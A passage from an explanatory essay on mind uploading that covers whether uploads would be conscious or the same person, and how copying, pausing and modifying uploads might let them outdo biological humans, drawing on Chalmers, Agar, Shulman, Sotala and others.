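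Investors are already funding brain research to improve AI. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company that wants to build brain-inspired models that use much less power than today's. The reported $500 million is five times what Schons thinks a complete map of a mouse brain would cost. A company like this would want to use any discovery about how brains learn, but it would have little reason to continue the research until it could copy a person.

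The history of AI gives some reason to doubt that the effect would be large. Artificial neural networks began as a loose imitation of neurons, and research on vision inspired one important design, but most of the advances behind modern language models came from mathematics and engineering. But this record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody has had an accurate emulation of even a small piece of cortex to borrow from. A wiring map alone would reveal less than a working model, since it doesn't contain the learning rules.

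Brain mapping has already benefited AI through software. Google Research built a library called TensorStore to handle the enormous datasets that brain mapping produces, and machine-learning researchers now use it widely.

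## Would an uploaded mind be conscious, and would it be the same person?

An upload could be conscious and still not be the person whose brain was scanned. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher Chalmers (2014) illustrates this with an imagined twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kind of experiences as Chalmers, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. Evidence that uploads are conscious would therefore not settle whether anyone survives uploading.

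### Replacing neurons with chips

On consciousness, Chalmers sides with functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts work together, not on what they are made of. His main argument is in an earlier paper, *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels.

To describe a system's functional organisation, one lists its components, the states each component can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on earlier states and on inputs. The list leaves out what the components are made of. Chalmers claims that if two systems share an organisation, in enough detail to fix everything they are disposed to do, they have the same experiences. The first part of his case goes like this:

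1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a conscious person has the same organisation as the person but feels nothing.
2. There could then be a series of systems between the person and the copy, each with one more neuron swapped for a chip that does the same job.
3. Every system in the series behaves identically, because the organisation never changes.
4. Somewhere along the series, experience must either vanish at a single step or fade gradually.
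5. If it vanishes, swapping one neuron can switch off a whole mind. No known fundamental law of nature has jumps like that.
6. If it fades, some system in the middle has dim experiences and sincerely believes they are vivid.
7. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the supposition in step 1 is probably false.

Joe is Chalmers's name for the system in step 6. At a basketball game, Joe admires the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains about the noise but experiences only a distant rumble. Joe is rational and paying attention, but he is wrong about nearly everything he feels.

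This argument shows at most that the silicon copy feels something. The copy might still see blue where the person sees red, so Chalmers adds a second thought experiment. If the colours do differ, they must change somewhere along a series of brains that are 10 per cent silicon, 20 per cent silicon and so on. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them, so two neighbours in the series must have noticeably different experiences. Those neighbours differ in only a tenth of the brain, and a surgeon could give one person both versions of that tenth, with a switch between them. Each flip would change the colour the person sees when looking at an apple, but the person would notice nothing. Chalmers calls these "dancing qualia" and finds them even harder to believe in than fading ones.

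Chalmers accepts that people can be badly wrong about their experience, as when some blind patients insist that they can see. But he argues that these patients have impaired reasoning, unlike Joe. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, still thinks introspection could miss a real change, because if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals after the switch as before, the person will report no change whether or not there was one.

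This is a serious objection, because the setup of the thought experiment determines what the person will report. Chalmers says carrying it out would be pointless, since we already know the person would report nothing odd. The reports would be the same whichever view is true, so they can't show which one is. His argument therefore depends on the premise that rational, attentive beings are roughly right about their own experience. That premise is plausible, but all the evidence for it comes from beings with biological brains.

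The conclusion also depends on whether a computer can have the right organisation. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons and similar cells can have it. Under such laws, the principle would be true and no upload would be conscious.

Running an upload on ordinary computers goes a step further than building a brain of silicon neurons, because each chip would update many neurons, about 4.3 million in the 20,000-chip upload described earlier. Chalmers addresses this step with a thought experiment in which tiny people replace the neurons. They then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until a single clerk does everything. He thinks the experience would continue, though it would not be the clerk's. Many people who would accept a silicon neuron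 will doubt that a filing system could be conscious.

### The case against conscious computers

John Searle, a philosopher who argued that computers cannot think, saw consciousness as a biological process, like digestion. *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (Agar, 2011) summarises his Chinese Room thought experiment. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with an enormous rule book in English. He receives slips of paper with Chinese characters on them and follows the rules to write other characters in reply. People outside think they are communicating with a native speaker, but Searle understands none of the Chinese. He thinks every computer likewise follows rules without understanding anything.

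In a related thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, the population of China acts out the workings of a brain. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* says that Block relies on how odd it seems for a nation to have a mind, while Searle asks the reader to imagine being inside the system and running the program.

Functionalists answer that Searle is only one component of the room, and that nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese either. Chalmers replies to Block that it is just as strange for 100 billion neurons to produce a mind, yet they do. The Chinese Room is also a better objection to chatbots than to uploads, because a rule book that produces the right answers only simulates a speaker, whereas an upload would reproduce the brain processes behind the answers. But Searle thought that even water pipes arranged to reproduce a brain's organisation would not be conscious.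 The remaining disagreement comes mostly from opposing intuitions.

Searle also gave the neuron-replacement story a different ending, in which the patient goes blind as the chips go in and tries to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers has a good reply, which is that the remaining neurons behave exactly as they would have without the chips, and Searle does not think the chips can have thoughts, so neither could produce the patient's panic.

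People who deny that computers could be conscious often object that a simulated rainstorm is not wet. Chalmers agrees about rain, but replies that a simulated computer really does compute, because computing depends only on how a system is organised. He thinks the replacement argument shows that consciousness does too.

Under **integrated information theory**, the organisation that matters for consciousness is the hardware's physical connections, not the program it runs. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed the theory, and Christof Koch is its best-known supporter. It equates consciousness with integrated information, written Φ (phi), which measures how far a system's present state as a whole constrains its past and future, beyond what its parts do separately. Tononi and Koch argue that ordinary digital computers have so little Φ that even a perfect brain emulation running on one would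 not be conscious. A machine with physical connections like a brain's might be.

A functionalist would reply that this theory leads to a case like Joe's. If surgeons replaced a brain bit by bit with programs on ordinary processors, the theory implies that the patient's experience would shrink while everything they said stayed the same. Its supporters accept this. Critics add that the theory attributes consciousness to some simple grids of logic gates that do nothing intelligent, and supporters have largely accepted that too. If the theory is right, uploads should run on neuromorphic hardware that copies the brain's physical connections rather than on graphics chips.

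The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini divides the case for uploading into three assumptions: that realistic computer simulations of human brains are possible, that these simulations would have conscious minds, and that the original minds would survive in them. He considers the first two implausible and the third false. He also separates functionalism from the claim that the mind is a computation. A heart's function is to pump blood, which no program does, and consciousness might depend on a function like that. A functionalist can accept this and ask what the missing function is. Engineers could try to include it in the model if it affects how neurons signal. If it doesn't, losing it would leave every thought and report unchanged, as in Joe's case.

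Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, has recently argued that consciousness probably depends on being alive. In his view, brains evolved to keep bodies within safe limits, and basic feelings are closely tied to that task. Brains also lack the clean division between software and hardware that lets a program move from one machine to another. Seth therefore thinks Chalmers's perfect silicon neuron may be impossible, because what a neuron does is hard to separate from its metabolism. Functionalists can give Seth the same reply they give Piccinini, but the more of a cell's chemistry matters, the less likely it is that any practical upload would have the right organisation.

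Agar wonders whether an uploaded mind could run too fast to be conscious. The brain's fastest processes, such as those that keep us balanced, are unconscious, so thoughts that ran a million times faster might be too brief to experience. But those processes are fast compared with the rest of the brain, and speeding up everything equally would leave the relative speeds unchanged. Chalmers's list of components, states and rules also doesn't specify how fast the system must run.

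The replacement argument makes it more likely than not that a complete functional copy would be conscious. It is much less certain that an upload on ordinary chips would be complete in the relevant sense, so the median of 88 per cent that Caviola and Saad's survey participants gave for brain simulations looks high. Under any of these theories, an unconscious emulation could work as well as the person did, so uploads could outperform humans without being conscious.

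### One scan, two Daves

Suppose that on Monday Dave has his brain scanned harmlessly and in enough detail to upload him, which nobody can yet do. On Tuesday two people remember being Dave. Chalmers calls the original BioDave and the upload DigiDave. Now suppose instead that the scan destroys the brain, and only DigiDave wakes up. Assume that DigiDave is conscious in both cases.

| View | The scan spares the brain | The scan destroys the brain |
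|---|---|---|
| Biological | BioDave is Dave | Dave is dead |
| Psychological | Both qualify, but both cannot be Dave | DigiDave is Dave |
| Closest continuer | BioDave is Dave | DigiDave is Dave |
| Parfit | Dave has what matters in both | Dave has what matters in DigiDave |
| Branching identity | Dave continues as both | Dave continues as DigiDave |

On the biological view, a person lasts only as long as their brain or body does, so DigiDave is a new person in both cases, whatever he remembers. Caitlin Lienkaemper, one of the researchers interviewed by the McGovern Institute, similarly says she is her body as much as her thoughts, and doubts she would be alive in a meaningful sense as thoughts on a computer.

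On the psychological view, a person continues through memories and other mental states that cause later ones in the right way. The philosopher Eric Olson points out that we can hope to move into a computer, rather than create new people there, only if this view is true. The view has a problem if the original brain survives the scan. If BioDave and DigiDave were both identical to Dave, they would be identical to each other, but they can't be if by Wednesday one has a toothache and the other doesn't. Some philosophers therefore add a rule that one person can't continue as two. Under a strict version of that rule, Dave stopped existing on Monday, even though he walked out of the clinic unharmed.

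Others say the person survives as whichever successor is closest to the original. This view gives an answer in both cases, but it makes DigiDave's identity depend on whether a brain in another room is still working.

Derek Parfit, whose book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped this debate, concluded that we should care about psychological continuity rather than identity. A person can be psychologically continuous with two successors at once. If Parfit is right, Dave should be about as content with a destructive scan as with an ordinary night's sleep, even if philosophers never agree on whether DigiDave is Dave.

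Under Michael Cerullo's theory of branching identity, which he developed for cases like this, Dave's consciousness continues in both successors. Cerullo draws on split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. People can survive the loss of either half, so he thinks it would be odd if a person ended because both halves lived on separately. Researchers still dispute whether these patients really have two streams of consciousness. Carboncopies' *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* also defends branching, against the common view that Dave's stream of consciousness stays in his brain while a new one starts in the computer.

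If branching is true, it is unclear what Dave should expect on Monday night. One successor will wake in a bed and the other in a computer, and nobody will experience both. Parfit would describe these facts the same way, so it is hard to say what branching adds beyond applying the name "Dave" to both successors.

Philosophers are divided on personal identity. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 professionals in which 34 per cent favoured a psychological view of it and 17 per cent a biological one. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact copy from new matter. On that question, 38 per cent leaned towards survival and 31 per cent towards death. The 2020 edition added a question about uploading, and about 54 per cent leaned towards death and 27 per cent towards survival.

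Chalmers gives an optimistic and a pessimistic argument about whether an upload would be the same person. The pessimistic argument has two premises. The first is that if the scan leaves Dave's brain intact, the upload is not Dave, because the person with the original brain is. The second is that if the upload is not Dave in that case, destroying the brain cannot turn the upload into Dave. On this argument, a destructive scan kills Dave.

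The optimistic argument starts with surgeons replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits each month for 100 months. Replacing 1 per cent surely does not kill him, so he is still Dave after each month, and therefore after the last. The surgeons could do the same work in hours, minutes or seconds, and it is hard to see what speed would kill him. At the limit, they replace the whole brain at once, which looks much like a destructive scan.

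The two conclusions contradict each other, so at least one premise is false. Chalmers thinks the optimist should treat the harmless scan as a case of one person splitting into two. He thinks the pessimist should say that Dave survives gradual replacement only because of the intermediate, half-replaced brains. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before undergoing a destructive scan.

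If the pessimists are right, uploading makes new people. DigiDave could still think faster than Dave and live longer, so uploads could surpass humans even if everyone scanned died in the process. Whether Dave survived would still matter a great deal to him and to his heirs.

### Is gradual replacement safer?

Chalmers is confident that gradual replacement is the safest way to upload. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2015) argues that gradual replacement has no advantage over scan-and-copy for survival, assuming that both methods work perfectly. It compares each with a third procedure, in which tiny devices learn to imitate every neuron and then all take over at the same instant.

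They first argue that instant replacement is equivalent to a destructive scan, except that a scan puts the new brain farther away, across the room or beyond. But an artificial neuron cannot occupy the same space as the one it replaces, so even replacement in place moves each neuron's function by 10 to 100 microns. Over 86 billion neurons, that adds up to between 860 and 8,600 kilometres, and they see no reason why a few metres across a room should matter more.

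Adding up the distances is a poor argument, because no single thing travels the total distance. If a million people each take a one-metre step, nobody has gone 1,000 kilometres. Their better point is that any cut-off distance would be arbitrary. It would be strange if a person survived a move of 100 microns but not one of 100 metres, when the resulting brains were identical.

They then apply the same reasoning to time. Replacing a brain in 100 days means swapping about 10,000 neurons a second, and doing it in one day means a million a second. They see no principled way to pick a speed at which survival would turn into death, and they think it makes no sense to say that a faster procedure leaves someone partly Dave and partly a newcomer.

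Wiley and Koene quote the philosophers Corabi and Schneider, who object that a person would have to jump from the brain to the computer without passing through the space between, which ordinary objects don't do. Corabi and Schneider think gradual replacement faces the same difficulty, so they agree with Wiley and Koene that the methods succeed or fail together, but expect them to fail. Wiley and Koene avoid the jump by denying that minds have locations. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, thinks uploading requires a similar view, because a mind could be uploaded only if it were an abstract object, like a novel, which can exist in any number of copies. Leading theories of personal identity treat a mind as a particular thing, more like one printed book.

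Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* gives a different reply, arguing that speed can matter because it indicates whether an object's earlier states bring about its later ones, a relation called immanent causation. A tree that replaces its cells over the years is the same tree, because the cells that remain at each stage help to determine what happens next. If all its cells were swapped at once, little or nothing of the old tree would be left to do so, and the result would be a new tree. For the same reason, a crumbled Michelangelo statue rebuilt from its original matter would be a replica. The blog Conscious Entities' *Mind uploading does speed matter* (2015) also doubts that people who favour gradual replacement are really worried about distance.

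Weber shows that someone can reasonably accept gradual replacement and refuse a scan. He does not show that a scan would kill them, since people might persist in a different way from trees and statues. Wiley and Koene's argument is also narrower than its title suggests. To make the comparison fair, they imagine a scan that produces a physical brain of artificial neurons, identical down to the last atom to the one gradual replacement would produce. Their argument therefore doesn't cover an upload running on thousands of graphics chips, which would be a very different object.

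The choice of route is mostly theoretical for anyone alive today, because nobody knows how to replace living neurons one by one across a whole brain. Philosophers find this route the easiest to accept as survival, but engineers are further from offering it than any other.

### What an upload's word would be worth

Kurzweil expects uploads to convince us that they are conscious, because they will make us laugh and cry, and will get angry if we doubt them. Agar replies that they could persuade us and still be wrong. If Searle is correct, an upload would perform the machine equivalent of introspection, find what looked like overwhelming evidence that it was conscious, and sincerely report this without experiencing anything.

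A faithful upload would say it was conscious whether or not it was, because the original would have said so. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that uploads are conscious. If a conscious upload and an unconscious one would each report normal experience 95 per cent of the time, the report leaves the figure at 60 per cent. Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that missing consciousness would disrupt what an upload says. An unconscious one would then report normal experience only 76 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.8), and hearing the report would raise the probability to

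(0.6 × 0.95) ÷ (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.76) ≈ 65 per cent.

It would be much more informative if an upload said that colours had gone grey or that it felt nothing. The original would not have said this, so something must have gone wrong with the copy.

An upload's reports of its feelings should still count as stronger evidence of consciousness than a chatbot's. A language model learns to talk about feelings from text that people wrote, so it could do so without feeling anything. In a good emulation, the words "I'm in pain" would come from the same chain of causes as in the brain, and researchers could check this by tracing the activity that led to them. This advantage disappears if engineers filled in missing parts of the model by training it until it sounded like the person, because it might then have learned to give the right reports through different causes.

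People with partly artificial brains may not settle whether an uploaded mind would be conscious. Chalmers expects that once friends and relatives have had some brain tissue replaced and behave normally, few people will seriously think they have lost consciousness. He is probably right about public opinion, but Agar compares such a patient to someone with Alzheimer's disease whose electronic assistant supplies every forgotten name. If the implant worked perfectly, patients might never discover that their minds were shrinking. There is also no agreed instrument for checking. Lienkaemper notes that no theory of consciousness is developed enough for us to trust a measurement, and that a test that worked on human brains might not work on machines.

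Testimony is even weaker evidence of identity. BioDave and DigiDave would both sincerely say "I'm Dave", and for the same reasons. DigiDave would say it with equal conviction if the original Dave had died.

### Agar's wager

Agar argues that people should refuse to upload even if they think it would probably work. He calls the argument Searle's Wager, after Pascal's argument that it is prudent to believe in God. Uploading gives a person a longer life and a better mind if computers can be conscious, but kills the person if they cannot. Someone who refuses stays alive either way. Agar holds that uploading is irrational even for someone who is 80 per cent sure that computers can think.

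Let A be the value of staying biological, C the value of a successful upload, and p the chance of failure, with death counting as zero. Uploading has the higher expected value only if (1 − p) × C > A. If p is 20 per cent, C must be more than 1.25 times A.

That does not sound like much for a mind that might live for millennia, so Agar needs to show that the extra benefit is small. He expects medicine to offer very long, healthy lives before uploading becomes possible, which would make A large. He also thinks further gains would matter less and less to the people choosing. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average. And a vastly enhanced mind might stop caring about what the person had uploaded to protect, such as their children.

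In one passage, Agar says the wager requires only that the chance of Searle being right is above zero. Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objects that we cannot avoid everything that might kill us. On Agar's principle, nobody could cross the road. The IEET, a technology-ethics institute, explains in its account of the dispute that the principle would also rule out the modest brain implants Agar accepts, since these too might conceivably end consciousness. Levy adds that uploading is probably less likely to be fatal than Agar thinks.

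Agar later clarified that the risk has to be substantial, though he had already written in his 2011 article that a tiny probability would not be enough. In this form the wager is a reasonable warning to healthy people, but its conclusion depends on the benefits of uploading. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) likewise presents the wager as combining two claims, that uploading might mean death and that those likely to face the choice would gain little from it.

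Agar's wager also leaves out the possibility that an upload would be conscious but a different person, in which case the person who uploaded would not have survived. Someone who thinks an upload has an 80 per cent chance of being conscious and, if conscious, a 70 per cent chance of being the same person should put their chance of surviving at 56 per cent. C would then have to be about 1.8 times A for uploading to break even.

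However, A is close to zero for the people most likely to be uploaded first. Agar makes an exception for the terminally ill, who have little to lose, and people whose brains are scanned after death have no biological life left to lose. Both groups mainly risk wasting money and waking up to a life worse than not existing.

People who want their brains preserved have to choose a method, and the best choice depends on what they think survival requires. Chalmers compares reviving a frozen brain to waking someone from a long coma, which even someone with the biological view could accept as survival. Someone who believes that they are their brain should avoid aldehyde fixation because nobody can reverse it, even though it is better for scanning.

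## In what ways could uploaded people outdo biological humans, and would humans recognise it?

A faithful upload would start with its original's talents, so its first advantages would come from being a file, which people can copy, store, pause and send. Enhancement would have to come later, in what Chalmers describes as a separate step after the scan. Humans could easily see the benefits of copying but might struggle to judge an enhanced mind.

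### Life as a file

Copying a trained worker saves the cost of raising one. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, puts the cost of raising a child in the United States at $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years. But on today's chips, a copy's computer would cost $40,000 an hour, which would exceed the cost of raising a child within seven hours.

How much an upload would value its backups depends on what it believes about identity. One that accepted Parfit's view would regard an accident as losing a few days of memory, while one that thought a restored copy was a new person would fear accidents as much as anyone. Pausing is simpler, since a paused upload has no experiences and a five-year wait for an experiment would seem to take no time. The result would arrive no sooner, but the upload would save $350 million a year in running costs.

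Uploads could also travel as data. An upload of 4 petabytes would take 3.7 days to cross a link that carries 100 gigabits a second, which is longer than a flight from London to Sydney. If the computer in Sydney already had an old copy and only 1 per cent of the data had changed since, sending the changes would take 53 minutes. In his 2021 essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky points out that digital people could live anywhere that computers run, which would make it much easier for them to settle space. He accepts that they might be poor substitutes for humans in jobs that need a body or a meeting in person, depending on what robots are available.

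Human productivity varies a great deal with tiredness, boredom and distraction. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes saving an upload's state regularly and finding the moment when it worked best. Whenever a short task came in, the software would start a copy from the state saved at that moment, then delete the copy afterwards. If an upload normally works eight hours in every 24, cutting out sleep and leisure alone would triple its output per hour of computing. Shulman thinks the gain could be severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. Longer tasks are harder because each fresh copy lacks the last one's memories. One solution is to save a new state after the upload has learned the background to the task, and start later copies from there.

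Many people would refuse to be one of these short-lived copies. Karnofsky suggests that temporary copies could instead retire to a pleasant virtual life and run very slowly, which would take little computing power. But an upload that made 20 copies a day would have 7,300 retired copies after a year, and at 4 petabytes each they would need 29 exabytes of storage, more than many large data centres hold. Storing only the differences between the copies would reduce this.

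Uploads could also run better experiments on themselves than psychologists can run on people today. Karnofsky's example is meditation. People who meditate differ from people who don't in many other ways, so a fair trial has to assign large numbers of people at random. An upload could make a copy, have the copy meditate for several years, perhaps at a higher speed, and compare the two. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16 × (s ÷ d)² people in each group, where d is the size of the effect and s is how much people vary. If the effect is one-fifth of the variation, each group needs 400 people. If copies of one person varied only a fifth as much as different people do, 16 copies per group would be enough to detect the same effect.

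The result would apply only to that person, but researchers could look for patterns across many such experiments. Karnofsky also imagines copies hearing the same argument from speakers who appear to differ in race or gender, to test whether prejudice affects their conclusions. The same methods would make abuse easy, because anyone who controlled a copy could try anything on it. He therefore expects good results only if society enforces consent and basic rights for digital people.

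### One expert, a thousand copies

If 1,000 copies of one expert work at human speed for a year, and each puts in 2,000 hours, they do as much work as the original could do in 1,000 years. On today's chips this would cost $80 billion, so the example assumes much cheaper computing. What the copies achieve depends on how much of the job they can do side by side. Sotala uses Amdahl's law to work this out. If n workers can share a fraction f of a job, and one worker has to do the rest, they finish

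1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/n)

times faster than one worker alone. A thousand copies would do a fully shareable job 1,000 times faster. If they could share 99 per cent of it, they would be 91 times faster, and if they could share half, not quite twice as fast. The table compares them with a single copy running at five times human speed, about the most that current chips could manage.

| Job | One expert | 1,000 copies | One copy at five times the speed |
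|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing 1 million legal files, one hour each | 500 years | 6 months | 100 years |
| Writing a large program: 100 years of work, 95 per cent shareable | 100 years | 5.1 years | 20 years |
| Developing a theory through one long chain of thought | 10 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| Running a medical trial: 5 years of following patients, 1 year of shareable office work | 6 years | Just over 5 years | 5.2 years |

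Copying an uploaded worker would help greatly with going through files, which the copies could divide among themselves, but not with developing a theory, where each idea depends on the one before. Neither copying uploads nor running them faster would speed up a clinical trial much, because its pace depends on how quickly the patients' bodies respond. Sotala adds that extra workers can take on a larger problem even when they can't finish the original one sooner. For instance, the copies could run many trials at once if they could find enough patients.

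Copies could also try different approaches to a hard problem. If each approach has a 1 per cent chance of working, at least one of 1,000 independent approaches would almost certainly succeed. But the copies would share training, habits and blind spots. If they thought of only 50 different approaches, their chance of success would be 39 per cent (1 − 0.99^50). A group of 1,000 experts with varied backgrounds might do considerably better.

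In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the Oxford roadmap, describes three forms that a mind far beyond ours could take, summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds and is especially good at work they can divide. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is beyond humans in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

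Uploads could move towards the first two forms without anyone understanding how brains produce thought. A thousand copies would not get far towards the second, though, since some companies already employ hundreds of thousands of people with much more varied skills. The guide argues that speed is generally more useful than having more people. For example, someone running at ten times human speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching at once would be only a bit faster than one.

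Readers of the guide also debated whether more scientists make more discoveries. One counted significant advances on four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed science's limited capacity to notice and spread new ideas. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that many people could have done the first experiments, but that each of his own had been far more complicated than the last. This evidence is informal, and lists of great advances may favour old ones. But under either explanation, 1,000 copies of a great scientist would probably make far fewer than 1,000 times as many great discoveries.

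Hardware would limit copying too. Sotala estimated that a digital mind as good at hacking as the best malware writers could run 12,000 copies of itself on other people's computers, assuming each copy needed 10^13 operations a second. An event-driven model of a human brain would need about 32,000 times as many operations, so the hacked computers could not run even one upload.

### Superorganisms

Copies of one person might cooperate far better than strangers do. Shulman uses the word "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Such a group could use and delete peak-state copies without anyone objecting. Its members might accept deletion because they believe they survive as long as a close copy does, or because they care more about the cause than their own survival, as some soldiers do.

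Uploads would also be easier to trust than humans. A government could test one saved upload exhaustively, with staged temptations and direct inspection of its software, and then make any number of copies with the same loyalties. Replacing each copy with a fresh one after a short time would stop its values from drifting. Shulman thinks a state could staff its whole army and police force this way, and use them either to protect a liberal constitution or to make a tyranny permanent. Rival states could enforce a treaty with joint teams of uploaded inspectors. Regularly restoring the inspectors from an earlier saved copy would erase their memory of any military secrets they had seen.

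Shulman's most alarming example is a war in which the side that strikes first destroys its enemy but loses 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. That would be a disaster for ordinary people, but it might be no worse than routine deletions for a superorganism that could replace its members as soon as it built more hardware.

Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values have greater drawbacks than Shulman assumes. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with all their skills. A group that kept returning to a single version would lose what the other copies had learned. Hanson thinks contracts could provide most of the same benefits. Before making a copy, an upload could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to run. He also points out that people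 share values and loyalty much more in teams and firms than in nations. He expects groups of copies to be somewhat larger than today's close-knit groups, but far smaller than a civilisation.

Hanson is probably right about work that takes months to learn, and Shulman about short, repetitive tasks. Both rely on people keeping an agreement to end their own lives, and someone who agreed in advance might feel differently after waking up as the temporary copy. An employer could test a few copies to see whether they keep the agreement, since others from the same saved state would probably react the same way.

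### Why improving a mind is harder than copying it

Sotala describes many ways a digital mind might improve itself, such as removing boredom and fatigue, correcting its biases, or adding a region that processes computer code as directly as the visual cortex processes scenes. Improvements to software can bring large gains. On one production-planning problem, performance improved 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

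But the programmers who wrote that software knew what each part was for. An upload would consist of rules for how neurons behave and the settings of 170 trillion synapses. An engineer could make the rules run more efficiently, which would save money but not change the person's thoughts. The habits of reasoning that someone might want to improve are in the synapses, where nobody knows how to find them. Sotala accepts that most of the advantages beyond speed and copying depend on how easy minds are to modify, and that uploads may be harder to modify than an AI designed to be modified.

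Changes to a brain also interact. A drug that helps someone concentrate may keep them awake, and poor sleep makes it harder to concentrate. If researchers had 100 small edits that each seemed to help, there would be 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Testing every pair for a month at real-time speed would cost more than $140 billion at today's prices, and a month might be too short to reveal slow damage.

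Small chemical changes can alter someone's character. A few drinks, for example, can make a cautious person reckless. Shulman expects most experiments imitating drugs, surgery or genetic changes would leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill. Researchers would delete the failures and build on the rare successes. If uploads are conscious, improving a few of them this way would harm a great many people.

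Better teaching would be safer. Shulman suggests training thousands of copies by different methods and starting the next round from the best performers. If the copies' test scores had a standard deviation of 3 per cent, the best of 1,000 would typically score about 10 per cent above average. But if half of the variance were due to luck, the lasting gain would be only about 5 per cent. Ten rounds at that rate would raise scores by 63 per cent, though the gains would probably shrink as the easiest improvements were used up.

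Merging two minds is the most speculative idea. Sotala imagines minds exchanging thoughts directly, or sharing a skill as a self-contained module that any mind could add. Neurons in different people's brains don't match one to one, so someone would have to translate the skill. Two copies of the same person start with matching neurons but soon diverge. One copy might strengthen a synapse by 10 per cent while learning Spanish, and the other might weaken the same synapse by 10 per cent while learning the violin. Averaging them would cancel both changes, so copies would probably have to share what they had learned by talking, though they might misunderstand each other less often than strangers do.

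### More well-being for the money?

Uploads might also be better than biological humans at turning resources into well-being. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) calls a being that does this with superhuman efficiency a "super-beneficiary", and describes nine ways in which digital minds could become one. Three could apply even to faithful uploads: they could multiply quickly, they might become cheaper to support than humans, and they could run faster, which would give them more experience in each calendar year. A rich upload might be able to buy a thousand extra years of life by paying for more hardware, which a rich human can't do.

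The other six ways mostly involve changing a mind or designing a new one. A designer could make pleasures more frequent or more intense. The mind could have preferences that are easy to satisfy, or unusually strong ones. It could achieve more of the things that many philosophers think make a life good, such as knowledge and friendship. The designer could also choose the size of mind that produces the most well-being for the resources it uses, which need not be human size.

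Evolution gives some reason to think that pleasures more intense than humans feel are possible. An animal caught in a fire can quickly lose all its future chances to reproduce, but no single meal or mating brings a comparable gain. Natural selection may therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, and a designer could correct this imbalance in an uploaded mind. Someone with that control could also create misery worse than any human has felt.

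The arguments about preferences are weaker. A designer could create a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist, but few people would call it well off. The strength of a preference is also hard to define. In the standard theory, multiplying all of a person's utilities by ten changes none of their choices, so we can't tell from choices alone whether one being wants something more than another does.

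At today's prices, uploads would be a very inefficient way to produce well-being. Running one continuously would cost $350 million a year, enough to support 10,000 biological people at $35,000 each. It would also use 14 megawatts, about as much energy as 140,000 people get from food. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a case where the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If that means food energy, each mind would have to run on less than one watt, about 17 million times less than on current chips. Their argument is about mature technology, so present costs don't refute it, but we can infer little from it about the first uploads.

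*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points to an apparent confusion between individuals and groups. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as a single being, but rapid copying only adds more beings. A million uploads with ordinary lives would together have a great deal of well-being, even if none was better off than a human.

Digital minds, even conscious ones, might also feel nothing good or bad. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin note that few theories explain what makes an experience pleasant in terms that could apply outside an animal brain. This is less of a worry for a faithful upload, which would copy whatever processes produce pleasure in humans, than for a mind of a new design. But an upload that accepted enough changes to feel constant bliss might no longer be the same person.

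Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise rather than humans giving up everything, with 99.99 per cent of resources going to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. They think that in a vastly richer world, ordinary humans might find this at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything.

### What humans could recognise

People can recognise many kinds of superiority without having it themselves. They could count the files that 1,000 copies of an upload review, mark an upload's exams, or check that it was still alive after 200 years. They can often check answers they could not have found. IBM's computer Deep Blue was evaluating 200 million positions a second when it beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and anyone who knew the rules could see that it had won. Better political or moral judgement would be harder to recognise, because people disagree about what counts as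 a good result and may wait decades to see it.

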